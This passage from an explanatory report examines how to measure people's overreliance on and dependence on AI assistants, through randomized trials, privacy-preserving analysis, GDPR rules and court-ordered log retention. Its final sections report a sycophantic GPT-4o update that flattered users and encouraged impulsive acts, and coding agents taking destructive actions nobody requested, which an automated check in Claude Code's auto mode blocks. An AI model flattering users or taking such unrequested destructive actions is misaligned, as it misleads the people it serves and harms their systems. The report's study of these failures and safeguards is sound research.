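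Microsoft's own rollout of coding agents in early 2026 had the same kind of outcome but no random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI merged 24% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they otherwise would have. They predicted adopters' output without the tools from the earlier output of adopters and of engineers who never used either tool. As a check, they repeated the analysis with an invented start date in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, which could easily be chance. So adopters weren't already exceeding their predicted output at that point, though some may have started using an agent in January because a busy period was starting.

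An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it as when none had. The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer and found 50% more merged pull requests in weeks with at least five days of use than in weeks with none. They call this an association, because engineers may use agents most in weeks with easier tasks.

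Random assignment would have removed these doubts about who adopted the tools and when. It would not have shown whether engineers merged code they should have rejected, because flawed and good changes add equally to the count of merged changes. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that this count may miss declines in quality.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) came closer to measuring those downsides, also without random assignment. It compared 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Programmers may have submitted agents' code without correcting it, which would be overreliance. But reviewers may also have become stricter about AI-written code, or programmers may have attempted more ambitious changes.

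### Trials that test students without AI

Schools routinely test students without their tools, so education trials have come closer to answering the question. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a field experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students. They randomly assigned each class to practise mathematics with one of two GPT-4 chatbots or with only the usual notes and textbook. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum, according to Ramirez (2026). GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. After practising, all the students took an exam without AI.

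| | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | no clear difference |

The 127% gain and the 17% loss come from different versions of the chatbot, but Ramirez reports them together, as if the same students had experienced both.

The control group never had either chatbot, so losing a chatbot's help can't explain the 17% shortfall. The shortfall suggests that students with GPT Base let it do work they needed to do themselves, which is overreliance in a class meant to teach them. Some of the shortfall may instead come from students learning GPT Base's mistakes, since it got the problems wrong about half the time. The exam also came right after practice, so it shows that students learned less that day but not that the problem lasted.

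AI access does not always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. The difference may be due to the task, since a chatbot that explains a new subject may help people learn it, whereas one that solves exercises can take away the practice.

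The clearest warning about interpreting the effect of offering a tool comes from the University of Maryland. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, working paper, October 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in fall 2025. The university wanted evidence before giving the tutor to all 40,000 students, and 15 of the 30 instructors were randomly assigned to receive it, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). The tutor used GPT-4o and drew on material the instructor had selected.

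| Outcome | Effect of being offered the tutor |
|---|---|
| Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 standard deviations |
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 (p < 0.10) |
| Participation in online course activities, sections of the same course | −0.90 |
| Days active on the course site, sections of the same course | −0.51 |

These are large effects, yet only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the tutor affected grades only through use, and the usage rate was also 15% in the same-course sections, the effect on users would be −0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about −2.5 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, concludes that any real effect must have come from something other than use of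 the tutor.

For example, instructors might have taught differently once they had the tutor, or the two groups of instructors might have differed by chance in how they graded. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that overreliance on the tutor lowered grades. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university's provost, who is also one of the researchers, said the study had produced no clear findings.

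Even with heavy use, final grades would have been an imperfect measure of learning, because they can include homework that students in either group could do with another chatbot. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which mostly used proctored pen-and-paper exams instead, reports that AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.59. Because students took these exams without AI, the gain is much better evidence of learning than higher grades would be.

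### A trial of emotional dependence

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined platform data with a randomized trial. The platform study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Signs of emotional engagement were rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. As with OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance, these data could not show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment.

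*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a randomized trial in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

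The most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. But participants chose how long to use it, so self-selection could explain this result as easily as it could the platform data. The randomly assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but also slightly less emotionally dependent. Voice seemed to be better than text for people who used it briefly, but not for heavy users.

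The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can compare ways of using the product but can't show whether using it creates dependence. Each of the nine conditions had about 109 people, so a comparison of two of them can reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more, before any adjustment for starting scores. Participants averaged around five minutes a day, whereas in the platform data the problem seems to lie with people who use ChatGPT far more.

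### Shared tools, short trials and changing models

Colleagues who use the tool can reduce the measured difference between the groups. Some control workers in the Copilot experiment obtained licences, and the formula for the effect of use corrects for that, but not for control workers who never open Copilot and still rely on a colleague's AI-written summary. Suppose the tool raises serious errors from 4 to 7 per 100 documents among its users, and their summaries raise the rate to 5 in the control group. The measured difference would then be 2 errors per 100 documents, when the true effect is 3.

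Assigning whole teams or classes reduces this problem but makes the estimate less precise. People in one class share a teacher, so each additional student adds less information than an independent person would. The usual correction is

effective number of people = actual number ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

The Maryland trial had about 79 students per instructor. If we assume a within-group correlation of 0.1 for illustration, its 2,379 students would provide as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 0.08 to 0.24 standard deviations.

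Dependence is especially hard to measure in a short trial. Time on email fell in the first month of the Copilot experiment, but a worker may take years to lose the ability to write a report. Finding no loss of skill after 28 days, or even six months, is therefore weak evidence that none will occur later.

The assistant may also change during the trial. Groups studied at the same time remain comparable, but an average over the whole period may not describe any version still in use. Suppose an assistant errs in 4% of outputs for three months and users catch 60% of the errors. An update then cuts the error rate to 1%, and users, who now check less, catch only 20% of the errors. If both versions are used equally, the overall catch rate is 52%, because most of the errors came from the old version. A company should record which version produced each output and report results for each version separately.

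Dropout can also bias a trial's results. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, a 2026 trial of an AI tutor for science pupils, lost 33.2% of its control group and 27.7% of its tutor group before the final test. Pupils with the tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. In the worst case, the additional pupils who stayed in the tutor group were all among its highest scorers, and removing them would cut the advantage roughly in half.

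### When people refuse to work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The trial randomly assigned whether 16 developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The result is now of historical interest because it applies to the tools of early 2025.

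METR began a larger trial in August 2025. By February 2026 it considered the data unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem.

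METR's (2026) estimates are hard to interpret for this reason. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. For example, if AI cuts the time by 80% on 3 of a developer's 10 equally long tasks and by 10% on the other 7, the average saving is 31%, but it will appear to be only 10% if the developer withholds the first 3 tasks.

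Refusals to work without AI are even more damaging to a study of overreliance, because the people who refuse may be the ones who depend on AI most. METR's design is also limited for this purpose because each developer worked both with and without AI. A lasting loss of skill would have slowed their unaided tasks and made AI look more helpful.

METR has since piloted a design that gives everyone AI and the same task, so nobody can withhold a task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone spent eight hours making the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because this design compares one assistant with another, it can't show what people would have done without AI.

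### A rollout that would detect overreliance

A suitable trial needs work that reviewers can check. Suppose a company sells an assistant that drafts reports from a client's source documents. It recruits firms that don't yet use such a tool and randomly assigns whole teams to one of three groups. The first gets no assistant for a year, the second gets the assistant, and the third gets the assistant with a reminder to compare each draft with its sources before sending it. The reminder doesn't make checking easier, so it tests whether people check less than is worthwhile without it.

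The company audits a random sample of finished reports from all three groups, and the reviewers don't know which group wrote them. In the two groups with the assistant, they also audit the original drafts, which gives the catch rate. At the end of the year, everyone works without the assistant for two weeks and then writes a short report from the same set of documents under supervision. The delay gives people time to get used to working alone, and the first group supplies the never-exposed comparison. An invented set of results might look like this:

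| | No assistant | Assistant | Assistant and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per report | 120 | 80 | 82 |
| Drafts with a serious error | – | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | – | 40% | 70% |
| Finished reports with a serious error | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Unassisted score, in standard deviations from the first group | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With an ordinary rollout, we could compare only the first two columns and would correctly conclude that the assistant saves time and reduces errors. Detecting overreliance requires the third column, where two more minutes of work per report prevent a serious error in 3% of reports. The extra checking is therefore worthwhile if a serious error wastes more than 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67 minutes. The people without the reminder were checking too little if such errors typically waste three hours, but their light checking was sensible if errors waste only half an hour.

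The last row shows some dependence. If the offer raised use from 20% to 70%, the effect on the people who used the assistant because of the offer is −0.20, as in the earlier example. The company should also record each person's use of other chatbots and analyze everyone it originally assigned, even those who stopped using the assistant. It should count people who refuse the final test separately, because their scores can't be recovered.

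Detecting dependence would require the largest sample. The audit needs about 760 finished reports per group to distinguish an error rate of 6% from one of 3%, if every report comes from a different, independent person. The unassisted test needs about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 0.10, or about 2,300 if they work in teams of ten with a within-team correlation of 0.05. Low use would make this test impractical. If the offer raised use by only 15 percentage points, the same harm to users would appear as a difference of 0.03, and the company would need almost 18,000 people per group, even without the allowance for teams.

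If everybody already uses a company's assistant, the company has nobody to put in the first group. It can still randomly assign the reminder among its current users and audit their reports, which would measure overreliance but not dependence.

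## What does the measurement cost in privacy?

A rollout with a final test can detect dependence, but it doesn't show how people become dependent. To see that, researchers would have to follow the same person's conversations for months. Suppose that in January someone asks a chatbot to check an email to their sister. In March they ask it to write one, and in June they ask whether they should keep seeing her. Each request is ordinary on its own, but together they suggest that the person is handing over decisions they used to make.

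The most informative conversations are also among the most private. Sharma and colleagues found high rates of potential harm in conversations about relationships and health, for example. These conversations also describe people who never agreed to take part in a study, such as the sister.

Following 10,000 people for six months, at ten conversations a week each, would mean linking 260 conversations per person, or 2.6 million in total. That is less than twice the 1.5 million separate conversations in the Claude study. But 260 linked conversations could identify a person even without a name, because few people share the same combination of job, illness, town and family.

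### How Clio limits what researchers see

Anthropic built Clio, the tool behind the Claude study, so that its staff could analyse conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
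3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see only the groups that remain after screening. The definition of private information is broad enough to include details that point to a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

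To test these layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of the text at each stage on a scale from 1 to 5. A request to write an email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, scores 3, the lowest acceptable rating, because it narrows the writer down to several thousand people. The test covered 5,000 conversations:

| Stage | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | about 10% |
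| Summaries of single conversations | about 1.5% |
| Descriptions of groups | none |

The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. The zero in the last row is less certain than it looks, because it is based on few group descriptions. There would be only 50 if each group held 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs. That is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent, as with the 50 conversations used to check the grader. The rating model may also overlook the same details as the models that wrote the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues accept that failures at different stages could coincide, and they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

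Outside tests have produced conflicting results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on published results from real conversations and could not identify any user. But the specialists linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

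The two tests assumed different attackers, so the second does not refute the first. Anthropic considers the attack in *CLIOPATRA* impractical for an outsider, who would not know a study's question or dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know these details, because Anthropic now lets other institutions design studies.

For safety investigations, Anthropic's staff run Clio without two of these protections, the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorized people can trace the results to individual accounts. The separation of research from accounts is therefore a company policy that Anthropic could change.

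### What the protections cost in validity

Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Their method therefore can't distinguish between these two invented situations:

| | Brief difficulties | Lasting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People with flagged conversations | 1,000 | 50 |
| Flagged conversations per person | 1 | 20 |
| Total flagged conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |

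In the first case, many people had one bad day. In the second, a few people may have become dependent.

Permission to link a person's conversations would not be enough, because a random sample of conversations contains only fragments of each person's history. If a study samples 1% of conversations, someone who has 40 in a month has only a 6% chance of appearing more than once. Researchers would have to choose people at random and then collect everything those people wrote.

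Minimum group sizes also hide rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. Suppose 1 in 2,500 conversations shows severe dependence and the minimum is 50 conversations. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 40, so the category would disappear from the results. A larger sample would restore it, but if researchers compared new users with experienced ones, each group would also have to reach the minimum.

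Suppressing a small category doesn't always conceal it. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. A reader can work out that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organization.

Privacy protections also prevent researchers from checking the model's judgments against the conversations. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations but received only aggregate results. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and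 creative use. Anthropic removed the results of one question because it suspected that the wording had led the model to make errors.

Such mistakes could easily exaggerate overreliance. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. If researchers asked "How did this user rely too much on the assistant?" and didn't allow the answer "they didn't", every conversation would seem to contain overreliance.

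The existing privacy tests also provide little evidence about the long-term studies needed to measure dependence. Anthropic argues that nobody can identify users by combining its studies, because each study draws its own random sample. It says it would revisit this conclusion if it supported research that follows people over time.

### Following people who agree to it

Researchers can avoid many of these limits by asking for permission, as in an opt-in panel, where people agree to be followed for a set period. Anthropic does something similar with its interview studies. In its privacy notice for Anthropic Interviewer, it tells participants that it may analyse their answers from several studies together to see how their views change, and may combine those answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

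A panel for studying dependence would have to go further and link the conversations themselves. Its members could also let trained reviewers read some conversations to check the grader's ratings. Reviewing conversations without clear permission is risky. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action from September 2026 in which two users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review conversations without consent.

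Dependent users may be less willing than others to join a panel. Suppose 1% of users are dependent, and 2% of them accept the invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. Then 0.4% of the panel would be dependent, less than half the true rate. A panel is therefore better for studying how dependence develops than for estimating how common it is. Members may also write differently when they know researchers will read their conversations.

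Donated chat histories avoid that last problem, because the donors wrote the messages before they heard of the study. Many chatbots let users download their conversations, and European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. The programmers who published their coding sessions for *SWE-chat* made a similar donation. A donated history can provide years of messages immediately, whereas a new panel needs months to collect the same evidence.

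Donors can delete embarrassing conversations before donating, however, and these may be the ones that show dependence. A history from one chatbot also leaves out the others a person uses, so someone who switches products may seem to have stopped relying on AI. And the donor's consent doesn't cover the friends, patients or colleagues the conversations describe. Researchers can reduce the risk to these people with a program that removes names on the donor's computer and shows the donor what remains before sending it.

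### Analysis on the user's device

A program on the user's device could also do the whole analysis and send only the result. This adds little protection for users of an ordinary chatbot, because the company already has their conversations on its servers. It helps more with evidence from outside the chat, such as the screenshots and keystrokes required for the offloading score, which few people would want to send to a company. A local program could compute the score, delete the recordings and send one number.

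As with Clio, the researchers would then be unable to check whether the program had interpreted the screenshots correctly, but they could first test the program on volunteers who agreed to share their recordings.

Google has described a related approach for data on its servers. It builds on *federated analytics*, in which devices analyse data locally and share only what is needed for a combined result. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) adds trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the server's operator can't inspect. A language model analyses the data there, and Google receives only totals with random noise added.

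### What differential privacy does to a count

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular user. A method has a privacy budget of ε if, for every possible result,

probability with the user ≤ e^ε × probability without the user

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. A smaller budget gives stronger protection. At a budget of 0.1, e^0.1 is about 1.105, so one person's participation can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

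To publish a count, a company can add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a sharp peak there. The size of the noise is

scale = largest change one person can make to the count ÷ ε

standard deviation = √2 × scale

If each user can change the number of flagged users by at most one, a budget of 0.1 gives a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14. The effect depends on how many users the company flagged:

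| Users flagged | Noise as a share of the count | Range for 95% of published counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 970 to 1,030 |
| 20 | 71% | −10 to 50 |

The noise barely affects the larger count but makes the smaller one too inaccurate to use. A company could publish the total number of users with signs of dependence, but not a useful breakdown by country or age if each group contained only 20 such users.

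Following people over time requires more noise, because each new result about the same people uses up more of the privacy budget. If a company publishes six monthly counts and wants a total budget of 0.1, it can use only about 0.017 for each. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to about 85, which is too large to detect an increase from 100 flagged users to 150. The company could instead accept weaker protection or publish one count for the whole period.

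The amount of noise needed also depends on whether the company counts people or conversations. If one user can contribute up to ten flagged conversations, the noise must be ten times as large to hide that user, with a standard deviation of about 141.

Google researchers have applied differential privacy to descriptions of conversations as well as counts. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that groups chats, extracts keywords and summarizes the groups with a differential privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used the system to study requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana, although the researchers could not view the requests themselves. This suggests that the method works for broad trends. Severe dependence is harder to study, because the guarantee works by hiding any one person's contribution,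 and there may be only a few severely dependent users.

### European data-protection rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all of these methods when they use personal data. Its main requirements would affect a study of dependence as follows:

| Rule | Consequence for the study |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The company needs a ground such as consent, or a legitimate interest that the user's own interests do not override. |
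| Sensitive data | Information that reveals health, religion, politics or sexuality needs a further ground, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research. |
| Limited purpose | A company that collected chats to provide a service can't reuse them for anything it likes. Research can be a compatible purpose if it has proper safeguards. |
| Limited data and storage | Researchers should collect only what they need and delete it when they no longer need it, though research can justify longer storage. |
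| Impact assessment | The company must assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high, as with large-scale analysis of health data. |
| Individual rights | Users can ask for a copy of their data, object to its use or request deletion, with some exceptions for research. |

The rule on sensitive data matters especially because the study itself may create such data. If a grader labels an account "severely dependent", the label could count as health data even if the user never mentioned an illness.

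Anonymous data fall outside the regulation, but replacing names with codes doesn't make data anonymous if the company can still link the data to people. Anthropic assesses its published results against three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The criteria require that no combination of details is unique to one person, that nobody can match the data to information held elsewhere, and that the data don't support specific conclusions about an individual.

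A linked chat history almost inevitably fails the first criterion, since no two people have the same sequence of conversations. A company could publish anonymous totals from a long-term study, but the linked histories used to calculate them would remain personal data for as long as they existed.

### When the employer does the measuring

Employers can monitor reliance more closely than outside researchers can. Clio's published studies leave out business accounts, but an employer may receive detailed records from its AI vendor. The employer can also compare those records with an employee's finished work, which a chatbot company seldom sees.

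Consent offers employees weak protection. Under the GDPR, it must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that most employees can refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. If 47 members of a 50-person department agree to monitoring, the manager knows which three did not. Employers therefore usually need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and they must tell staff what they collect and why. Some countries add their own rules. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor staff.

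Reliance scores are also a poor measure of individuals. If 200 employees each receive five wrong outputs from an assistant, and each employee has a 50% chance of catching any given error, about six will catch none and about six will catch all five. An employer who disciplined the first group and rewarded the second would be responding to chance.

The scores would become less accurate once staff knew about them. Employees can wait ten seconds before accepting a suggestion and then change a word, so that the telemetry looks as if they checked it. They might also stop reporting errors they had missed, and the employer would lose one of its few sources of ground truth. An employee may also have a high score because the employer told everyone to use the assistant as much as possible.

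Employees would be safer if an outside researcher held the individual records and gave the employer only averages for large groups, and if a written rule barred using the study in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. The employer could still see from the averages whether a reminder to check drafts improves the catch rate.

### Courts can demand stored conversations

A court may forbid a company to delete conversations that it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems. Other news organizations joined, and ChatGPT's logs became evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*) covered even data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws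 might require it to delete.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, including deleted chats, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

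A separate dispute concerned which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the plaintiffs asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later offered to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and on January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order sufficient to protect users. He also distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps, because users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

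The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and did not come from business, education or API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). That July, the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

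Even a small sample can include conversations from many users. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversation logs. If the total was 20 billion, a random sample of 20 million would include one in a thousand, and a user with 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

These conversations were mostly unconnected, whereas a research file that linked 260 conversations to each person would reveal far more if a court demanded it, even without names. The surest protection is not collecting the text. The next best is deleting it as soon as the grader has rated it and reviewers have checked a sample, and keeping only the ratings. But a court can suspend routine deletion, so a consent form should not guarantee it.

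### What each method has to collect

The methods differ greatly in how much they need to know about each person:

| Method | Data collected | Linked to one person? | How long researchers need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Approvals, edits and times, often without the text | Only to study changes with experience | Minutes to months |
| Analysis of single conversations | Full text of a sample | No | Until they have rated and checked it |
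| Linked chat histories | Full text of everything a person wrote | Yes | Months or years |
| Planted errors | One decision per person | No | Until they have counted the decisions |
| Diaries | Reports of tasks, feelings and alternatives | Yes | Days to weeks |
| Withdrawal studies | Work or well-being with and without the assistant | Yes | Weeks to months |
| Randomized rollout with a final test | Assigned group, amount of use and test score | Yes | Up to a year or more |

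Linked histories are the most intrusive method, yet they lack the comparison group needed to establish dependence. A randomized rollout with a final test includes a comparison group and doesn't require collecting any conversations. It requires little more than a code, a group assignment and a test score for each person. Linked histories are more useful for learning how dependence develops, and a few hundred volunteers may be enough for that.

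## What can developers do with the results?

A measure of reliance can alert a developer to a possible problem, but it rarely shows what to change. The developer first has to infer why users behave as they do, then change the product and test whether the change helped.

### From a signal to a tested change

When developers change a product to reduce overreliance, they have to test the change with a different measure from the one that prompted it. Suppose a company's assistant drafts contracts, and telemetry shows that users send 70% of the drafts unedited. The company infers that users aren't reading the drafts and adds a confirmation step, and the share sent unedited falls to 60%. This drop doesn't show that users are reading the drafts, because they may just be changing a word to get past the confirmation. The company could instead count the drafts with errors that reach clients.

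Signals differ in how much they justify:

| Signal | What else could explain it | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| High approval rate | Nearly all the requests deserved approval | Compare approval of risky and harmless requests |
| Large unedited insertions | Good output, or checking outside the product | Ask a sample of users whether they checked |
| More conversations flagged for dependence | False alarms, or a change in who uses the product | Audit a sample of the flags |
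| Low catch rate on known errors | Errors too minor to be worth checking for | Test a change to the product |
| Worse unaided work than a randomized group without the assistant | Chance or dropout | Test a change to the product |

Only known errors and unaided tests with a comparison group are specific enough to justify changing the product. The other signals justify further investigation. A company can still try an easy, reversible change, such as a reminder, on weaker evidence than it would need to remove a safeguard.

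### Claude Code's change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. An automated check now reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually.

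The 97% approval rate suggested that users approved by reflex, but it wasn't enough on its own to establish that. In the experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands while the automated check caught 89%, which supported the inference. The change doesn't make users more attentive, but it is meant to limit the damage when they aren't paying attention.

Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions from real use and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

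Because these are shares of flagged sessions, the same gap could appear if the two modes were equally dangerous, as in this invented example:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

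Auto mode could get more flags because it lets the agent work for longer, which gives the safety systems more actions to flag. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, so the comparison may instead understate auto mode's advantage. Users also chose their own mode.

Anthropic could have removed most of this doubt by delaying the new default for a random half of the users who had never chosen a setting. If the true rates were 63 and 24 harmful sessions per 100,000, a trial with about 46,000 independent sessions per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

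Another argument for the change is that many people had already stopped reviewing commands, either by turning off permission checks or by writing rules that allowed almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules, so it adds a check where there was none. However, people who had already chosen another default can keep it, so some of the least supervised sessions may continue as before.

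The objection to auto mode is that it removes human review instead of restoring people's attention. Someone who no longer sees individual commands knows less about what the agent is doing, and may be slower to notice a mistake that the check misses. They may also trust the check too much, which would be automation bias towards a second system. Anthropic reports no data on either risk. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, although people who use auto mode will get less practice at reviewing.

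A product could instead ask users to review only the riskiest actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. If users review each one for 10 seconds, they spend about 28 hours and, at the testers' rate, catch about 14 of the dangerous ones. Now suppose the product asks only about the 300 actions that an automated check rates riskiest, and these include 89 of the dangerous ones. Users spend 50 minutes, and they need to catch only 16% of the 89 to do as well as before. They might do much better, because nearly a third of the actions they review would be dangerous, which would give them more reason to read carefully.

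Automatically blocking the same 300 actions would stop all 89 dangerous ones, along with 211 harmless ones. Auto mode combines blocking with asking, since the agent sometimes asks the user after a block. The catch rate on those questions would show whether people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. The data it had published covered only Claude Code, and the result may not apply to other apps. A coding agent's mistakes often leave traces in files and version histories, but an assistant that sends a foolish email may cause harm that nobody can undo.

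### When users liked the wrong update

Anthropic supported its inference with an experiment in which the errors were known. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on what users liked and drew the wrong conclusion.

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

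During this stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The company looked at ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the model because of the favourable user data, and later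 called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which the training also rewarded. A model that learns to win approval will look better on such a test. The result may well have been accurate, since users probably did like the model at first. Sharma and colleagues later found that Claude users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that had the potential to distort their beliefs or decisions.

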